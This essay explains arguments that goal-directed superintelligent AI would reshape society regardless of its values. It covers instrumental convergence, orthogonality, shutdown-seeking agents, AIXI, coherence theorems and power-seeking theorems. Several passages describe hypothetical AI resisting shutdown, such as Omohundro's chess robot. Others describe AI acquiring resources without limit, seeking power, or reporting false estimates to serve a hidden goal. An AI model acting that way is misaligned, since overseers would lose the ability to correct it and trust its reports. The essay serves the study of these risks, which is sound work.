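# How highly capable, goal-directed AI could reshape society and nature whatever its values

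## The claim and its terms

The value-independence claim is that an AI system able to take in vast amounts of information and pursue goals at superhuman scale would reshape human society and the natural world whatever it valued. It grew out of a debate about the dangers of advanced AI that took shape around 2008. People who make the claim may be asserting up to three things: that the effects would be large, that systems with very different values would cause much the same kind of change, and that the change would be bad. The effects could be large without being bad or similar across systems. A machine that cured most diseases would have enormous effects that few people would regret, and two machines could each transform a continent, one leaving behind forest and the other server halls.

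### Agents, goals and capability

A goal-directed system, or agent, chooses its actions by how much it expects them to contribute to some outcome. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A language model that has only learned to imitate human text is not goal-directed by this standard, but developers usually make it so by then training it to follow instructions and earn good ratings from people. An agent pursues its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals only as a means to other goals. Its values are its final goals together with the weight it gives each. Winning is a final goal for a chess program, while a supply of electricity would be an instrumental goal if the program could plan for one.

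Economists describe such choices with expected utility. The agent attaches a number, the utility, to every outcome, and scores an action by averaging those numbers, weighting each by the probability the agent gives it:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action and o runs over the possible outcomes. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave in 2008, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. Suppose the robot's utility function assigns 1 to each future win and 0 to everything else. If the robot lets someone switch it off, it wins no more games, so the expected utility is 0. If it resists, it has a one-in-ten chance of staying on and winning another 500 games, so the expected utility is 0.1 × 500 = 50. Resisting has the higher expected utility, even though nobody gave the robot a goal of surviving. If the utility function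 also subtracts 100 for overriding the owner, resisting scores 50 − 100 = −50, and the robot lets itself be switched off. Much of the dispute over the value-independence claim is about which of these two robots better models the machines people will build.

"Sufficiently capable" usually means superintelligent. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, define superintelligence as AI that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They illustrate the scale with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo does not qualify because it is superhuman only at the board game Go. A superintelligence would still be bound by the laws of physics and the limits of computation.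 Other definitions are stricter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a meeting of more than a hundred people, reserves the word for AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond human level.

No system meets either definition in late 2026, but some of the required abilities already exist. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems have proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. A language model can also read several books in seconds, so the premise about taking in information already largely holds. The premise about pursuing goals holds to some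 degree.

Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what the people concerned want. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, observes that some writers also call a system misaligned because its behaviour turned out to cause harm, which makes misalignment an explanation for any failure. That usage rules out by definition a system with good values and bad effects, since the bad effects would count as proof of bad values. Großmann's example is an imaginary AI that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its makers could reasonably have called it aligned, and they would not be wrong even if transformers caused harm decades later.

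### Where the argument comes from

The argument goes back to a short conference paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, printed February 2008), which set out to show that AI systems with harmless goals can still be harmful. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", including drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. In the talk, he supported the resource drive with a single sentence, saying that space, time, matter and free energy help with almost all goals. He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he allowed from the start that designers might prevent the behavior he predicted.

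Four years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) divided the case into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. Bostrom defines intelligence fairly narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and this skill can serve any goal. One can imagine a brilliant machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build.

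The philosophers Müller and Cannon objected in 2021 that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at ethics, and would see that its goal was a poor one. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine would judge any new goal by the one it already has. If a machine that exists to make paperclips considered preserving ecosystems instead, it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips would result. In most situations it would make more by keeping its goal. It would do better to change its goal if, for example, a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did. Häggström leaves open what would follow if moral realism were true, that is, if there were moral facts that did not depend on anyone's goals. Bostrom's reply to that worry is that an agent could plan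 superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp such facts.

The reply works best for a machine with one clear goal. It is less clear whether it works for a system whose training has left it with a jumble of inclinations, and Häggström doubts that even humans have clear final goals. Still, orthogonality only has to be roughly right for the value-independence claim to have content. If every superintelligence ended up with the same values, "whatever it valued" would cover only one set of values.

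Bostrom's other thesis is instrumental convergence: some means are useful "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He discusses five: survival, preserving one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Preserving its present goals helps an agent because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still wants to.

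### Four readings of "whatever it valued"

A "wide range" of goals is less than all of them, and later statements are sometimes bolder. *The Veto Variable* (2026), for instance, has capable agents converging "whatever their terminal goal", though it goes on to note an objection from decision theory that the tendency is only a bias. The phrase can bear at least four meanings:

1. The every-goal reading: a sufficiently capable system would reshape the world under any goal it could possibly have.
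2. The most-goals reading: it would do so under most goals, and the exceptions are rare.
3. The same-change reading: systems with different goals would bring about the same kind of change.
4. The response reading: the change comes from how people and institutions react to capable systems, whatever those systems pursue.

A claim about "most" goals requires a way of counting them, because there are infinitely many possible goals and different ways of counting may give different answers. A claim about most of the goals one could write down is also different from a claim about most of the goals anyone would install.

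Whether AIs with different values would change the world in the same way depends on how coarsely one describes the change. Bostrom's argument implies that a machine that calculates digits of pi and a machine that makes paperclips would both have reason to gather matter and energy without limit. The first would fill the land with computers and the second with wire factories. That difference hardly matters to a farmer who used to own the land, but it matters a good deal to someone asking what the planet will look like in a century. Bostrom predicts only that a superintelligence would pursue the means that many different goals share, and he expects its particular actions to be hard to foresee.

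The response reading differs because the cause is not the system's own pursuit of a goal. Großmann argues that AI systems can damage a society through competition, institutional reactions and feedback loops even when each system does what its users want. This argument doesn't require the systems to be superintelligent, or even very agentic.

### The system that switches itself off

A single counterexample shows that the every-goal reading is false. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, consider an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Given access to its own off-button, it "will simply push it and be done". However intelligent it is, it would gain nothing from more resources and would be trying not to survive. The *Basic AI drives* entry on the LessWrong Wiki, part of an online forum about reasoning and AI, gives a second counterexample, a system that aims to use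 as few resources as possible.

A system that aims only to avoid disturbing anything itself is another counterexample. But a system that aims to keep everything as it is has a reason to stop everyone else from changing anything. If a superintelligence succeeded in this, it would transform society about as thoroughly as one that aimed to make as many paperclips as possible.

Such exceptions matter less because, as Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge, there would normally be nothing to gain from designing an AI with a safe, easily reached goal that is of no use to anyone. They propose making a shutdown-seeking AI useful by putting obstacles in front of its shutdown button and giving it access in exchange for completing tasks. But an AI that has to earn its shutdown will work hard, and its effects on the world will then depend on the tasks its owners set.

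Modest goals are not reliable exceptions either. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could keep checking that there really were 32, and keep acquiring resources for further checks. Goldstein and Robinson spell out the assumptions this depends on: the agent maximises expected utility, never becomes completely certain of anything, and values only having reached the target. An agent that also counted the time and resources spent on checking as a loss would stop at some point, and one whose goal had a deadline might largely avoid the problem.

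Developers do not pick goals at random, which can also count against the value-independence claim. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an artificial agent may have a rich set of final goals, including respect for what people want. Even if survival helps the agent achieve one of these goals, it may not help with the set as a whole, and a catastrophe would badly set back many goals. Developers could also build systems without goals, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes.

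Other pressures favour more acquisitive systems. Training can instil the wrong goal, so a developer who wants an AI to make a thousand paperclips may get one that tries to make as many as possible. Thorstad finds that existing designs for agents that accept shutdown sacrifice a good deal of performance, which gives competitors a reason not to use them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that systems which do not prioritise power are likely to lose influence to those that do. Developers will almost certainly weed out idle systems, but whether they end up with restrained or acquisitive ones depends on training methods, markets and law, and cannot be determined by counting possible goals.

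### One system or many

Bostrom's boldest conclusions concern what he calls a singleton, here a superintelligent agent that has no serious rivals and can set policy for the whole world. Such an agent would have reason to gather resources from far beyond the Earth even if it cared only about one small region. It could use the extra resources to improve its calculations and strengthen the region's defences, and self-copying spacecraft would make them easy to gather. He is more cautious about agents that compete with others of similar power. They may not find expansion worthwhile, and a latecomer may find nothing left to take. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches the compatible conclusion that the idea that agents seek power contains some truth but may predict little, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

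The number of machines is a poor guide to which case applies. A single superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues describe it, might consist of millions of copies that share what they learn. If the copies also share a goal, they may act as one agent, and the reasoning about singletons could apply to them. If thousands of owners each run copies under their own instructions, no single set of values determines the outcome. Großmann's argument is then more relevant than Bostrom's, because systems that each behave well can still cause harm together, and people may gradually lose influence without any machine seizing it.

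### What would count as evidence

The most-goals reading depends partly on mathematics. A theorem showing that most goals, on some defensible way of counting, favour keeping options open and gathering resources would support it. The reading would be weaker if this tendency were slight or depended on how goals are counted. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading theorems do not establish a thesis strong enough to support the usual fears. Even a strong theorem would leave open whether the goals developers give AI systems resemble the ones it covers.

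The cleanest test of the same-change reading is an experiment that keeps the system fixed and varies only its goal. If resource-gathering or resistance to shutdown appears under most goals, that supports the reading. If behaviour changes with the goal, or the resistance disappears when someone rewords the instructions, that counts against it. A rougher test is whether states, churches and companies with very different aims have changed land and people in similar ways. These institutions all consist of human beings with much the same needs, so similar effects would be weaker evidence than they seem.

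Testing the response reading requires observing AI in wide use, and fields such as chess where machines already outperform people. Similar social effects around systems with different objectives would support the reading, but it would be weakened if changing a system's objective without changing its abilities made those effects disappear.

Models of optimisation, growth and energy use are mainly useful for estimating how much a capable agent could change and how soon physical limits would stop it. They are of little use for judging whether the change would be bad. That requires a standard for judging outcomes, which people may struggle to apply to the choices of a system that plans better than they do.

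## What "rational" means for a system more capable than its judges

People who call a choice rational may mean that it served the chooser's goals well, or that the goals were worth having. The difference seldom matters when people judge one another, because most of them want broadly similar things, but it matters a great deal when they judge a machine that plans better than they do and may not share their goals. If such a machine flooded a valley, its residents would want to know whether the machine had foreseen something they had missed or placed no value on the valley.

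### Means and ends

Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, made a similar distinction in the early twentieth century. People act in an instrumentally rational way when they choose what to do by weighing ends, means and side effects against one another, and in a value-rational way when they do something because it is right in itself, whatever its prospects of success. A doctor who stays in a besieged city because she can save more lives there is instrumentally rational, while one who stays because doctors do not abandon their patients is value-rational. Most definitions of rationality in AI research are instrumental, since they take the agent's goals as given and measure how well it pursues them.

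Expected utility is the usual measure of whether a choice is rational. Suppose a navigation system can send a car by the ordinary road or over a bridge. Trying the bridge saves 30 minutes if it is open and loses 60 if it is shut. If the system thinks the bridge is 80% likely to be open, the expected gain from trying it is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes. At 60%, the expected gain is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 60 = −6 minutes, so the ordinary road is better. The two routes are equally good at a probability of two thirds. Two systems with the same goal can therefore choose different routes and both be rational, because they have different information. A shut bridge doesn't prove that trying it was a mistake, since the calculation uses only the probabilities the system had beforehand.

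### Rationality with limited time

Working out the best choice takes time. Russell and Subramanian (1995) conclude in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that no agent can maximise expected utility at every instant except in trivial environments. A chess program could be rational in a weaker sense by eventually finding the move that was best when it started thinking, but it might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, proposed the study of "bounded rationality" instead. His agents satisfice, meaning they go through the options until one meets a preset standard.

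An agent can also weigh the benefit of thinking against the time it takes. Suppose the navigation system gives the bridge an 80% chance of being open but could look up whether it is. It would then cross if the bridge was open and stay on the road if not, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 30 = 24 minutes instead of 12. Looking it up is therefore worth a delay of up to 12 minutes. Russell and Subramanian point out that working out how much to think is often harder than the original problem. They apply their own standard, bounded optimality, to whole programs rather than single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine could run would do better in the situations it faces. They showed how to construct such programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting plant as an example.

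By this standard, one bad decision does not make a system irrational, because a program without that fault might do worse elsewhere. The standard also depends on the hardware, so a shortcut that is sensible on a phone may be foolish in a data centre. An outsider would find the standard hard to apply, because showing that a machine falls short would mean finding a better program for it.

More computing power can make systems individually more rational but collectively worse off. Russell and Subramanian cite a result by the game theorist Abraham Neyman about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the players have unlimited computing power and play a fixed number of rounds, betrayal is the only equilibrium, but if their memories are small enough compared with the number of rounds,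 an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists.

### A score for general intelligence

A route-planner that is perfect on its own streets may be helpless anywhere else. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, wanted a measure that would count breadth as well. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment, in their sense, is anything that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and a numerical reward. The score is

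Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ ranges over every environment that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The score adds up V across all these environments, halving an environment's weight for each extra digit in its description. An environment with a 10-digit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-digit description.

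Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 counts as wrong on intelligence tests.

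Hutter had already described the agent that would get the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. Before each action, AIXI considers every program that would have produced the observations and rewards it has received so far. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra digit of length. For each possible action, it then calculates the total reward it can expect if it chooses as well as possible at every later step, and it takes the action with the highest total. As Genewein and colleagues explain, a specialised program may beat AIXI on a particular set of tasks, but no agent has a higher weighted average score.

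Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out the calculation. It would have to run every possible program, including those that never stop, and there is no general method for identifying those. Researchers have designed approximations that improve with more computing power, but these remain impractical.

AIXI also stands outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen, touches only the controller and never has to consider what the game will do to him. A real machine is part of its environment and much smaller than it, so it cannot hold a complete model of the world. It may not even be clear what choosing the best action means. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can take $5 or $10 and decides by searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. With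 enough time, it finds a proof that taking the $10 would bring nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the program does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true, so further thought will not correct the error. Genewein and colleagues report a recent extension of the theory in which the agent can reason about itself and others like it as parts of the environment. Any system able to reshape society would need a similar ability, since its own effects would be a large part of what it had to predict.

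Like Bostrom's definition of intelligence, the Legg–Hutter score does not depend on whether goals are good or bad, so an environment that rewards cruelty counts as much as an equally simple one that rewards kindness. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the score is also a slightly odd guide to impact, because people care about how a system performs in the actual world, not about its average performance over all computable ones.

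### Efficiency relative to an observer

These standards are not much use to someone who has to deal with a machine without knowing how it works. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a standard that depends on the observer. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls a system efficient relative to an observer if it makes no errors that the observer could systematically predict.

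Epistemic efficiency concerns the system's beliefs. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but an observer should not expect its estimate to be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could also use any reasoning that revealed the error. Arbital's analogy is a heavily traded stock market. Prices are sometimes badly wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which big companies' shares will rise or fall by 10% over the next month.

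A system is instrumentally efficient, relative to an observer, if its strategy achieves at least as much, by the system's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of. Arbital's companion entry, *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, illustrates this by comparing the chess programs of 1985 with those of 2015. A moderately strong amateur might beat the older program and notice quirks in its play, such as a tendency to move its queen. An ordinary player can't find such quirks in the newer program or predict its moves, but can predict that it will win. The player can explain each move only by saying that it helps the program win, and if a move looks bad, the player has probably missed something.

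Suppose someone predicts that a machine built to make paperclips would keep people alive as trading partners because people are productive. If an observer can think of a plan that produces more paperclips without people, the prediction fails, because the machine would have thought of that plan too. The same test applies to more alarming predictions. Anyone who claims that a machine would seize land to reach its goal has to show that it could not reach that goal more efficiently some other way.

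Arbital's reasoning works less well if the observer has information the system lacks. A ferryman who has just watched the gates close on the bridge can predict that a navigation system using last night's data will underestimate travel times. Everything relevant in chess is on the board, but much of what matters in a town may be known only to its residents, and a system would have to ask or watch them to learn it.

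Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the entry's comments that little of practical interest changes when a system becomes efficient relative to humanity. He argued that discussions of superintelligence are usually about systems that are smarter than people in some ways, and that becoming smarter in every way doesn't fundamentally change the safety problem or the system's economic value, though it does make it harder for people to do anything useful. A reply in the same thread concedes that writers often assume more efficiency than their conclusions need, but defends the idea as a quick way to reject bad predictions.

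Christiano seems to be right about the size of a system's effects. A machine with a few glaring blind spots could still transform an economy, and the blind spots might make the results worse. The threshold matters more for the people judging the machine, because below it they can sometimes know that it has made a mistake.

### What a detour reveals

A strategy's instrumental efficiency depends on the system's own preferences, which an observer may not know. Suppose a driver thinks a bridge is 80% likely to be open, but the navigation system avoids it. The system may have better information and put the chance at 60%. Or its estimate may match the driver's, but its goal may be something other than a quick journey, such as keeping traffic out of a district whose residents have paid for quiet. The driver can't tell which from the route alone, because it is the same in both cases.

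Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the difficulty is general. They split an agent into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because a planner can produce the same behaviour regardless of the reward.

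Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out such absurdities. One explanation is that the navigation system wants to save time, thinks the bridge is 60% likely to be open, and chooses well. Another reverses both its aim and its competence, so that it wants to waste time and always picks the option that serves this aim worst. The reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour in every situation and is about as simple. An even simpler explanation is that the system wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. This part of their case is less rigorous than the proof, because an explanation's simplicity depends on the programming language used to write it.

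Observers therefore need assumptions that they cannot get from the behaviour alone. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of them. There is less reason to think these assumptions would fit a machine.

If observers know a system's goal, they can infer some of its beliefs from its behaviour. Suppose they know that the navigation system cares only about minutes. They can raise the amount of time the bridge saves, keep the time lost to a closure at 60 minutes, and see when the system changes its route. If it switches when the saving reaches 40 minutes, it must put the chance that the bridge is open at 60%, because 0.6 × 40 = 0.4 × 60. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that extends this method. If an agent's utility function is known and it chooses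 nearly optimally in a large enough range of altered environments, its choices reveal approximately how it models the relevant causes and effects. The theorem assumes that the agent's decisions do not themselves change the environment, which would hardly be true of a system that was reshaping a society. Levine adds that if neither the goal nor the model of the world is known, observers cannot in general identify them from behaviour.

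Besides observing a system's behaviour, developers can study its internal workings and read the text in which many language models reason before they answer. Levine warns that this text is becoming less reliable as evidence, because newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

### More than one defensible choice

Another possible explanation for the detour is that the system does not maximise expected utility. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) set out the alternatives in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Nearly everyone agrees that a rational agent should discard any option that is never better than some other option and sometimes worse. Several options usually remain, and no rule for choosing among them is best in all circumstances. A Bayesian assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and maximises expected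 utility. A maximin agent picks the option with the least bad worst case. A minimax-regret agent considers how far each option could fall short of the best choice in each state of the world, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

For the bridge, in minutes saved compared with the ordinary road, the figures are:

| | Bridge open | Bridge shut | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
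| Try the bridge | 30 | −60 | −60 | 60 |
| Take the road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

An agent following either cautious rule would take the road, while a Bayesian who thought the bridge had an 80% chance of being open would take the bridge. The cautious rules can also disagree with each other. If the bridge saved 60 minutes when open and added 30 when shut, the worst case would still favour the road, but the largest regret would be 30 minutes for the bridge and 60 for the road, so the regret rule would favour the bridge. Dominitz and Manski regard all three rules as reasonable and say that decision theory does not rank them.

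The three rules can still disagree when a system has a great deal of data. They recommend the same route to an agent that is certain about the bridge, but more data do not reduce every kind of uncertainty. Dominitz and Manski's example is an opinion poll from May 2024 in which fewer than 1.4% of the people approached responded, and 54.4% of those respondents supported Donald Trump. Without any assumptions about the people who did not respond, his true support could have been anywhere between 0.7% and 99.4%. Polling more people at the same response rate would not narrow that range. Pollsters narrow it by assuming that nonrespondents resemble respondents, which they cannot verify from the poll data.

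Much of what a powerful system would need to know depends on outcomes nobody can observe, such as what would have happened to a patient given the other drug, or to a country that had adopted the other policy. An ideal randomised trial would reveal the average effect, but in real trials patients drop out or fail to take the treatment. More computing power does not supply the missing observations. More evidence usually brings agents with different starting beliefs closer together, but here the evidence has no bearing on what they disagree about, so two flawless Bayesians could disagree for ever. There may therefore be more than one rational choice, even for a superintelligence.

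Dominitz and Manski expect current machine-learning methods to do no better than people at finding credible assumptions to fill such gaps. They do not rule out that some other form of intelligence might one day find a clear way to choose, much as nobody in the nineteenth century could have imagined quantum mechanics. Their argument is stronger about computing power than about capability in general, because, as they note, new kinds of data can close a gap that more of the same data cannot, and a capable agent could collect them. It might trace the people who ignored the poll, or try a policy in half the towns of a region. It would then be changing society to learn about it, and it could have reason to do so under many different goals.

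### Must a capable system maximise expected utility?

Many arguments about superintelligence assume that it would be an expected-utility maximiser. The usual basis for this is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, that is, sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. An agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

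- Completeness: for any two lotteries, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse its preference between them.
- Continuity: tiny changes in probability do not cause abrupt reversals.

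The theorem does not show that capable agents will meet the conditions. To argue that they will, people use money pumps. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it likes better. It starts with A, pays to get C, pays again to get B, and pays a third time to get A back. It now has A again and three dollars less. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), treats such losses as evidence that the preferences are irrational. Writers on AI conclude instead that advanced systems will not have such preferences. One reason to expect this, according to Levine, is that competition may weed out agents that others can exploit.

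The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the AI safety literature had for years cited theorems that do not exist. No theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility must end up with less of something they want and no more of anything else. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve exploitation, and the theorems that do either concern only beliefs or assume complete preferences. Thornley traces the error to another of Omohundro's papers, from 2007.

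Completeness is the weak point. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may have no preference between them and still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. If they were indifferent, valuing the two equally, the dollar would make them prefer the egg. They instead have a gap in their preferences, which completeness rules out.

There is a money pump for gaps too. An agent with no preference between the egg and the album might swap the egg for the album, then swap the album for the same egg with a chip in it, which is clearly worse than the original. But nothing compels it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that the agent never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this policy keeps the album. It never has to act against its preferences, and no money pump of this kind works on it. Gustafsson's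 arguments for the other three conditions all assume completeness, so they do not apply to this agent either. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of the field's reliance on preferences, the philosopher Sami Petersen has since formalized a rule of this sort.

Thornley shows that a capable agent could have gaps in its preferences without being worse off for it. The agents that developers train may not have such gaps, though, because some current methods make them less likely. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that developers generally collect data on human preferences by making people choose between two answers, with no option to say that the two are not comparable. The paper argues for dropping completeness where several aims compete. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring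 its actions, also reduces everything to a single number. But Levine cautions that a system trained on a score often does not adopt the score as its goal.

Adam Bales, another philosopher, questions whether avoiding money pumps is worth the effort. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports his view that behaving like an expected-utility maximiser can have significant drawbacks and brings limited benefits. An agent with circular preferences loses money only if it meets someone who knows about them and can offer the right trades. A con artist has easier ways to cheat it, such as lying. Exact maximisation also takes computing power that the agent could use to learn more about the world, so a bounded-optimal program might well leave a few rare inconsistencies uncorrected.

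Even if every superintelligence maximised expected utility, we could infer very little from that about what it would do. The agent that paid three dollars to get A back could be maximising the utility of having A at nine o'clock, C at ten, B at eleven and A at noon. With enough freedom in describing outcomes, we can find a utility function that fits any behaviour. Any conclusion that a system would gather resources or resist being switched off must therefore rest on what its utility function is about. Omohundro's chess robot resists because its utility depends on games it has yet to win. A robot whose utility depended only on making one particular series of movements would be just as coherent, but it would have no use for extra resources. The coherence argument still supports a weaker claim, that training and competition will probably remove the inconsistencies that most harm a system's performance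 in situations it often meets.

### When to defer

If a system is epistemically efficient relative to a person, that person should normally accept its estimates, because someone who cannot predict the direction of its errors cannot expect to improve its estimates by adjusting them. A driver who thinks a bridge is 80% likely to be open should switch to 60% if the system estimates 60% and has a better record. The driver can check that record without understanding the system's method, by seeing whether the bridge was open on about three in five of the days for which the system estimated 60%.

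People cannot replace such checks with a general proof that the system is trustworthy. Demski and Garrabrant mention an obstacle from logic, Löb's theorem. If a formal system could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if provable, it could prove every statement, including false ones. So a consistent reasoner that accepts only what it can prove cannot establish that all of its own proofs are reliable, let alone those of a more powerful reasoner. Trust in a more capable system has to rest on something weaker than proof, such as its past performance.

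Philosophers have studied the same problem with human experts. Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that a layperson can judge experts by their track records, by whether other experts agree with them, and by whether they have an interest in the answer. Someone who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether a predicted eclipse occurs. All of these tests are harder to apply to a superintelligence. Other AI systems may agree with it only because they were trained on much the same data. Its interests are themselves in doubt, and a system with the goal of keeping the bridge clear could report 60% when its own estimate was 80%. Its record on checkable questions is weak evidence of how well it answers questions that cannot be checked for decades, such as the long-term effects of reorganising an economy. The case for deference is strongest for short-term predictions that people can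 score and that the system gains nothing by distorting.

Being right about the facts does not settle which ends to pursue. A system may be right that a new bridge would save commuters 12 minutes a day, but people who agree on every relevant fact may still disagree about whether the saving is worth the loss of a riverside park. Decision theory cannot resolve this disagreement because, as Dominitz and Manski note, it takes the agent's preferences as given. A system also cannot discover what people want simply by becoming better at predicting them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer that can predict everything a person will do, and it still cannot tell what the person wants. They compare the result to David Hume's argument that no set of facts implies what ought to be. To learn people's ends, a system would have to ask them or borrow the assumptions that people use to interpret one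 another.

If there were moral facts and the system were good at finding them, people would have a reason to listen to it. But they could not check its moral claims by observation, as they can check the prediction of an eclipse, and a system that had found the moral facts might look much like one that argued persuasively for its own goals. Some philosophers see a further problem. Alison Hills, for example, holds that a person who takes moral views on trust lacks moral understanding, even if the views are correct. Others see little difference between trusting a reliable moral adviser and trusting a reliable doctor. On either view, people could still learn from the system's arguments. The system might show them that two of their aims conflict, or that a policy they support will defeat its own purpose, and they could change their minds for reasons they understood.

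In practice, facts and ends are hard to keep apart. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis, because they have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. If a navigation system reports that a bridge is open when the estimated probability is 80%, it accepts a one-in-five chance that the driver will lose an hour. It could report the probability instead and let the driver decide. But a system that ran a whole city's traffic would make thousands of such trade-offs every minute. Someone would have to decide in advance how to weigh most of them, probably whoever built or paid for the system.

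## Theorems about goals and power

The most-goals reading concerns agents whose goals nobody knows, so there seem to be hardly any premises from which to prove it. Researchers get round this by imagining that an agent's utility function is drawn at random, without favouring any outcome, and asking what the agent would do. If most draws lead to the same choice, that choice is a reasonable guess for an agent about which nothing else is known.

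### Drawing a goal at random

Suppose a machine can go through a left door, which leads to outcome A, or a right door, which lets it choose between B, C and D. If we draw a utility for each outcome by the same random procedure, and ignore ties, each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so the machine goes right with probability 3/4. If A is shutdown and the others are things the machine could do if it stayed on, it would stay on under three-quarters of random goals. With 99 things to do instead of three, the figure would be 99%. The machine doesn't have to value survival for this to happen, because its best outcome is usually one that requires staying on.

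Now suppose that a factory builds half of all machines to want A most, while the other half still have random goals. Only machines in the second half go right, and three-quarters of them do, so the share of all machines that go right falls to 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Most machines now choose shutdown, although neither the doors nor the machines' intelligence has changed. Any conclusion of this kind depends on an assumption about how goals are distributed.

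### Power as average success

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this sort of counting into a general theory in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. Each has a finite set of states and a set of actions, and the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent collects these rewards as it moves, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. A policy specifies an action for every state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards.

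Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by how well an agent in a given state would do on average, across many reward functions, if it acted optimally for each:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)]

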